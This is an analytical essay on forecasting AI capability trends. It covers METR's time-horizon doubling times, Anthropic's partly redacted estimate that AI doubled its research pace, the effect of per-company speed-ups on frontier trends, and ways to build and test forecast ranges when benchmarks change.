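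The trend also depends on which models are included. When dprkay removed the Mythos models, the recent trend rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models themselves. The two lines would soon cross, so the two rates probably won't both last. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, but the error bars are so large that the whole pattern could be noise.

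Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping rival developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

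Readers can therefore see the 1.9 and its range, but they can't judge METR's reasons for settling on about two or check its tentative estimate that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that Anthropic would also have given its more productive researchers more computing power for experiments, which reduces AI's own share to less than half.

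Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and Anthropic doubles its research compute, progress also doubles. The extra labour alone would have increased progress by 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). The difference matters for a forecast because the money and chips needed to keep doubling compute may run out, even if AI keeps making researchers more productive.

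### One speed-up per company

A trend fitted to the best models across all companies can bend when a new company takes the lead, even if no company has just sped up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) applies this idea to METR's findings. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up then, but did so by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company sped up once and led the field afterward.

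Suppose company A improves by 6 points a year and doubles that rate after one year, while company B improves by 8 points a year and doubles its rate after two years:

| Year | Company A | Company B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| 3.25 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 4.25 | 45 | 49 | 49 |

The best score rises by 6 points a year, then 12, then 16. An analyst who saw only the last column would place the second acceleration at year 3.25, when B overtakes A, although B sped up 15 months earlier. The analyst would also estimate that the rate rose by a factor of 1.33, when B's rate doubled. Most seriously, the analyst might expect a third acceleration, because the frontier seems to speed up repeatedly. On nostalgebraist's account, there is no evidence in the record that a company that has already sped up will do so again.

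Epoch AI's values support the difference in timing. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It then jumped by 7.6 points with o1-mini the following month and rose by about 16 points a year until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by about 11 points a year between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus and by about 13 points a year from then until autumn 2025, with no clear change of pace in 2024. However, OpenAI's speed-up looks much larger than twofold in these data because they start with GPT-4 and leave out the earlier rise from GPT-3.5.

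The different dates also help explain why METR's estimate dropped from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included every developer. One of the added developers, OpenAI, had already sped up during METR's baseline period. In Epoch AI's values, the overall frontier rose by about 15 points a year in that period, compared with 13 for Anthropic. Dividing the same recent rate by this higher baseline would lower the estimate from 1.9 to about 1.65, which is roughly half of the drop.

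nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later than it had at OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not yet good enough, so they may not be needed to explain a similar one in 2025. METR's view overlaps with this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration. The idea that Anthropic was catching up is also older than the assessment. In spring 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed it alongside an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute.

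Loss curves could help test whether reinforcement learning alone explains a speed-up. If reinforcement learning barely changes loss, as Kaplan reports, a speed-up it alone caused should appear in the ECI but not in pretraining loss. OpenAI's 2024 acceleration fits this pattern, because its loss was nearly flat. At Anthropic, loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the only cause there. Anthropic could settle more of the question by publishing the date, if any, when its loss curve bends, with an estimate of uncertainty.

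Fitting a separate trend to each company avoids the problem of changing leaders, but it leaves fewer points for each line and more chances to find a break by accident. Ho and colleagues' method gave false alarms in 38% of simulations. At that rate, an analyst who searched two companies' records independently would find at least one false break 62% of the time.

### What outsiders can check

Because OpenAI's test set is fixed, changes to the test can't produce a misleading trend. A fixed set also reduces random error in comparisons, because an unusually hard piece of code raises every model's loss. The trend could still drift if training data increasingly resemble the test, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the set is small. OpenAI could publish losses on several sets, measured per character of text so that the tokenizer doesn't matter. If the loss bent sharply in 2026 only on OpenAI's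 own code, that would be weak evidence about pretraining in general.

A complete list of models, including unreleased models and failed training runs, would show whether the developer had left out awkward results. This matters for gw's explanation because released models alone can't show whether a company trained nothing better for two years or trained better models and kept them private. The list also needs training dates. OpenAI's chart uses release or evaluation dates, so a model released six months after training appears six months too late. If the delays changed over time, they would change the slope even if every loss value was correct.

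A developer that discloses its redactions can't pass off selected evidence as all of it, but the disclosure doesn't show whether the missing evidence supports a higher or lower figure. An outside reviewer who sees the private version can sometimes tell readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

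METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates why the rounding mattered. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it was harder for it to notice that a record was missing than that a summary was misleading.

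Agreement with an independent measure is the strongest of these checks, provided that the two measures don't share the same fault. The ECI and the AECI might share one because they use closely related methods, so agreement between them mainly helps rule out simple mistakes in Anthropic's figures. Loss and the ECI are much less alike, so a break in trend that appeared in both would be more convincing, but disagreement between them is hard to interpret because both could be accurate.

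Developers could let METR or another outside evaluator measure part of a confidential series. The evaluator would test the oldest and newest base models on text it chose and publish only the difference in loss. Those two models would serve as anchor systems, and a mismatch with the developer's own figures would reveal drift. Adding the models from just before and after February 2026 would show whether the break also appears on text that OpenAI did not choose.

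## Stating a forecast that includes measurement error

After choosing the sources, correcting them and joining the versions, an analyst still has to turn the fitted line into a forecast date with a range around it. Suppose the question is when the time horizon will reach one working month, or 167 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. The target is about 31 times as long, or about five doublings away (log₂ 31.3 = 4.97).

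### Four dates from one starting point

METR has published doubling times for two versions of its task set and three periods. Each gives a different forecast from the same 320 minutes:

| Doubling time | Version and period | Months to 167 hours | Date | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.1, since 2024 | 14 | February 2027 | 93 hours |
| 131 days | 1.1, since 2023 | 21 | September 2027 | 37 hours |
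| 165 days | 1.0, since 2023 | 27 | February 2028 | 25 hours |
| 196 days | 1.0, or both combined, since 2019 | 32 | July 2028 | 19 hours |

The dates span almost a year and a half. An analyst who used only the 131-day fit, with its 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, would give a range of 17 to 26 months, about half as wide as the span of the dates. The other three doubling times lie outside that 95% interval.

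Choosing a period means predicting whether the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that recent growth is about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. If tenfold growth lasted for one year after Opus 4.5 and threefold growth followed, the horizon would reach 167 hours after about 24 months, compared with 18 months if tenfold growth continued throughout.

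### What resampling leaves out

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets at random from the existing one and repeating the analysis on each. It first draws families of related tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. A task can appear several times in a new dataset or not at all. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

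Resampling METR's existing tasks shows how much the result depends on which tasks of those kinds were included, but not how it would change with different kinds of tasks. The revision to version 1.1 did change the kinds of tasks, and it moved the doubling time almost to the lower end of the old interval.

Resampling also misses errors that the tasks share. If METR's estimated lengths for its longest tasks were all twice the true length, every draw would repeat the error, and the interval would be no wider relative to its centre.

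METR's intervals are too wide for some comparisons. METR points out that they overstate the variation between two runs of the same tasks, because they include error from the choice of tasks. Two models that attempt the same tasks share much of that error, but METR resamples separately for each model, so the published intervals don't show how closely the models' errors are related. An analyst who has the raw data should draw one set of tasks, recalculate every model's horizon on it, refit the trend, and then repeat the process with a new draw.

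### The present level and the slope

A forecast can be wrong because today's horizon is wrong or because the growth rate is wrong. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of a forecast t years ahead, in doublings, is

√(L² + (t × S)²)

where L is the standard error of the present level and S is the standard error of the slope in doublings a year. Opus 4.5's 95% interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which gives an L of about 0.54. The interval around the 131-day doubling time gives an S of 0.29. If the analyst also allows for the choice among the four slopes, with twice as much weight on the 131-day slope as on each of the others, S rises to about 0.85.

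| Source of uncertainty | After one year (doublings) | After five years (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Present level | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Slope, from the 131-day fit alone | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| Slope, including the choice among four fits | 0.85 | 4.2 |

On the 131-day fit alone, error in the level adds more uncertainty to the forecast than error in the slope for the first 22 months. Including the choice of slope shortens that period to about eight months. At five years, the slope adds more uncertainty in both cases. The slowest of the four lines gives a horizon of about 20 working months at that point, and the fastest gives more than 4,000 working years.

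The formula is approximate because the two errors are related in practice. If the newest model's horizon is overestimated, both the level and the fitted slope will be too high.

The target of the forecast also determines which errors matter. Suppose the forecast is about when METR will publish a horizon of 167 hours on its current tasks. An error that inflates all the human times by the same factor affects the starting point and the future measurement equally, so it doesn't change the date. But if the forecast is about when AI can do work that would really take a skilled person a month, it has to include the whole error. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for such an error, which is more than twice the standard error in the table.

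In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argued that the original study's most important results were the slope of the long-run trend and the date it implied for a one-month horizon, around 2030. The exact horizon of any one model mattered less. Kwa had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but at 131 days per doubling, that difference moves the forecast by less than four months, compared with more than 17 months for the choice among the four slopes.

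This is a good argument for spending more effort on the slope, but the forecast date can move even when the slope is stable. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the study, whereas its long-run trend implied about 2.4-fold. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, yet extending it from Opus 4.5 gives July 2028, well over a year earlier than Kwa's date. The newer models were above the old trend line, and starting a forecast from the latest one means assuming that later models will stay above it.

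### Building the range

An analyst can combine these uncertainties in five steps.

1. List every dataset that someone could reasonably defend using, with its version, period and corrections, before calculating any dates. Sources with an uncertain bias go in after partial pooling.
2. Fit each dataset separately and record the slope and its standard error.
3. Give each fit a weight that reflects how likely its slope is to describe the coming years, and write down the reasons.
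4. Add a term for future changes to the benchmark.
5. Recalculate the range with each dataset left out.

METR's four fits share most of their models and tasks, so the weights in the third step should not treat them as independent measurements of one slope. Combining the fits in proportion to their precision would give a standard error of about 0.12 doublings a year, smaller than that of any one fit. It is safer to treat them as alternatives. A computer picks one of the four slopes at random according to the weights, adds random errors to the slope and the level, and calculates the date. After many thousands of repetitions, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates form an 80% range.

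Past revisions give a rough guide for the fourth step. METR published versions of its task set in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it had to keep building longer ones. A forecast for two years ahead should therefore allow for at least two revisions. For the seven leading models with published horizons on both of the first two versions, the root-mean-square change was 0.60 doublings. If two future revisions have independent effects of that size, together they add an error of about 0.85 doublings.

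The table shows how the 80% range grows as the analyst adds each uncertainty. METR gave no interval for the 89-day doubling time, so the example assumes a standard error of 0.6 doublings a year. All figures are months from November 2025.

| What the forecast includes | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131-day slope and its interval | 19 | 21 | 25 |
| Also the uncertainty in the present level | 18 | 21 | 26 |
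| Also the other three slopes | 14 | 23 | 33 |
| Also two future revisions | 14 | 23 | 35 |

The final range runs from January 2027 to October 2028, with a median of October 2027. It is more than three times as wide as the first range, and most of the increase comes from the choice of slope. The revisions add little to the width because the slopes differ so much, but they would matter more in a forecast for the next few months.

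Leaving out the 89-day slope moves the 10th percentile from 14 to 17 months, and leaving out the 196-day slope moves the 90th percentile from 35 to 30 months. The median stays between 21 and 25 months whichever slope is left out, so it depends less on which slopes are included than the 10th and 90th percentiles do.

All four slopes come from METR, however, so this check can't reveal a fault in METR's methods. An analyst who left out METR would have to use something like the composite index of Ho and colleagues, whose growth corresponds to horizons doubling every 4.1 months. At that rate, the forecast date comes after about 20 months. But Ho and colleagues used METR's data to fit the conversion from index to horizon, so this forecast is not fully independent of METR either.

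### If the doubling time itself changes

Every line so far assumes a constant doubling time. A more general forecast lets each doubling take g times as long as the one before. If the first takes D days, n doublings take

D × (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g)

When g is 1, this becomes D × n. Below 1, progress speeds up, and the horizon becomes infinite after D/(1 − g) days. The table starts from 131 days:

| g | Time to 167 hours (4.97 doublings) | Time for 15 doublings |
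|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 1.7 years |
| 0.9 | 18 months | 2.8 years |
| 1.0 | 21 months | 5.4 years |
| 1.1 | 26 months | 11.4 years |

For the one-month horizon, the choice of g matters about as much as the choice of slope. For 15 doublings, it changes the answer almost sevenfold.

The existing data barely constrain g. Horizons doubled about 6.5 times between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. If each doubling had been 10% quicker than the last, the middle of that record would lie only about half a doubling below a straight line between the two ends. That gap is no larger than the standard error of Opus 4.5's horizon. The early part of the record also falls in the flat stretch of difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found, and that stretch could hide a bend of this size or create one.

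Kwa's study left accelerating trends out of its forecast because the rate of acceleration would have been a guess. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a parameter for this rate, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", in its model of AI timelines. According to Kwa, changing this parameter can move the model's date for the first AI that could take over an AI company's coding from 2028 to 2050. One of the model's developers replied that the range is unlimited, since the model also allows progress to slow down. With a constant doubling time and that developer's other settings, the date was 2035.

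A single uncertain measurement can also change the model's forecast substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) added METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. They took this to mean that AI itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

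They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the November speed-up. The median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers became February 2027. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, moved the forecast later, because growth between May and November was slower than in most of the futures that matched November alone. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty in the parameters.

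The 1.7 is much less certain than this use of it suggests. It is close to 2 to the power of 0.8, which is AI's contribution to a doubled pace if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Applying the same 80% share to METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3, gives 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, AI would have been speeding up progress no more in November than the second condition assumes for May. If AI's share were below half, as Tadepalli argues, a doubled pace would give a factor of at most 1.4.

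Lifland and colleagues also used several other extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so their overall view did not depend only on this filter. But a forecaster who filters simulations by a measurement should sample values for that measurement from its whole plausible range. Because the old model had given 1.7 such a low probability, its structure could also be wrong, and keeping the few simulations that matched would not fix that.

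### Testing a forecast after the benchmark changes

The benchmark a forecast refers to may no longer be in use when the forecast comes due. In late 2025, when the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR employee polled colleagues on the longest it would report by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that this would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. If their uncertainty was symmetric on a logarithmic scale, those answers imply a median of about 22 hours.

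Only 12 people answered the poll's first question, and 10 answered the second. The poll asked them to assume that METR would still be reporting something like the same measure, and they gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. METR has since revised its tasks twice. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the newest set, TH2.

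Taken at face value, 27 hours is a good result for the staff's forecasts. A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better. The staff's score is (0.32² + 0.29²)/2, or about 0.09, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% to both questions.

That score depends on how TH2 compares with the older tasks. Going from 320 minutes to 27 hours in about a year is 2.3 doublings, or one every 156 days. But Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year. One explanation for the difference is that TH2 gives strong models horizons about half as long as version 1.1 would. In that case, 27 hours on TH2 corresponds to about 53 hours on the older scale, so the answer to the 32-hour question becomes yes and the Brier score rises to 0.30.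 Random error in Opus 4.5's horizon could also explain the difference, since its interval runs from about 160 minutes to more than 640.

The comparison supports the staff's view that the horizon would probably pass 16 hours. That answer would change only if TH2 overstated horizons by a factor of about 1.7 relative to the older tasks, and the mismatch between the growth rates suggests that TH2 understates them. The answer to the 32-hour question is much less certain. The poll is also weak evidence of the staff's forecasting skill, because both questions concern the same number and METR could still publish a higher number before the end of December.

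The result is weak evidence about which of the slower slopes was right. The 165-day line gave 25 hours for November 2026 and the 131-day line gave 37, both within half a doubling of 27. The 89-day line gave 93 hours, which is too high by a factor of 3.4, or about 1.7 if TH2 halves the horizons. An analyst updating the range today should therefore give the 89-day slope less weight, but the error in the starting level is too large to rule that slope out.

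A similar problem affects Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026. The January median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours, so 27 hours is close to the centre. In March, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it on tasks like METR's. The January forecast was better on the published figures, but the March forecast could still be right on the older scale if TH2 understates horizons by a factor of 3.7.

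Some of the revision may have come from measurement error. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 100 hours in ten months takes about three doublings. The same growth from METR's alternative estimate of about eight hours would reach only 67 hours. When one new result changes a forecast this much, the forecaster should check how much that result would change under other reasonable analyses.

To test a growth forecast fairly, an evaluator should also measure the model the forecast starts from on the new tasks. If Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 2.7 hours on TH2, growth to 27 hours would be 3.3 doublings, compared with forecasts of 2.8 from the 131-day line and 4.1 from the 89-day line. A constant offset between the versions cancels out of this comparison, but an offset that changes with the horizon does not. If the old model can't be remeasured, the analyst has to convert the forecast from the old version's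 scale to the new one's and include the uncertainty of that conversion in the score.

### What to publish with the date

Costa proposes six things that anyone publishing a dated forecast should report:

1. The target, precisely enough to measure, and the population it refers to. For the worked example, this could be the first public model for which METR publishes a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours on its software tasks.
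2. The benchmark and its version, how its tasks have changed, and the method for linking versions.
3. The exact model, scaffold, tools, scoring method and computing budget.
4. How many systems have data on both quantities in the trend, such as compute and capability, and what the analyst assumes about the missing data.
5. Where the measurements came from, which of them share a source, and whether anyone has replicated them independently.
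6. A plan, fixed in advance, for testing the forecast even if the measurements change. It should use a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, or check how often the stated ranges contain the outcome.

The sixth item would have settled the question about METR's poll. The staff could have agreed beforehand whether to count a result on new tasks in its published form or only after converting it to the old scale.

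Costa accepts that a trend based on release dates can be useful even when compute figures are missing, but objects when forecasters leave such choices unstated and then present a narrow range as if it accounted for them. In the worked example, a reader who saw only the range of 19 to 25 months could not know that three other published slopes gave dates outside it.
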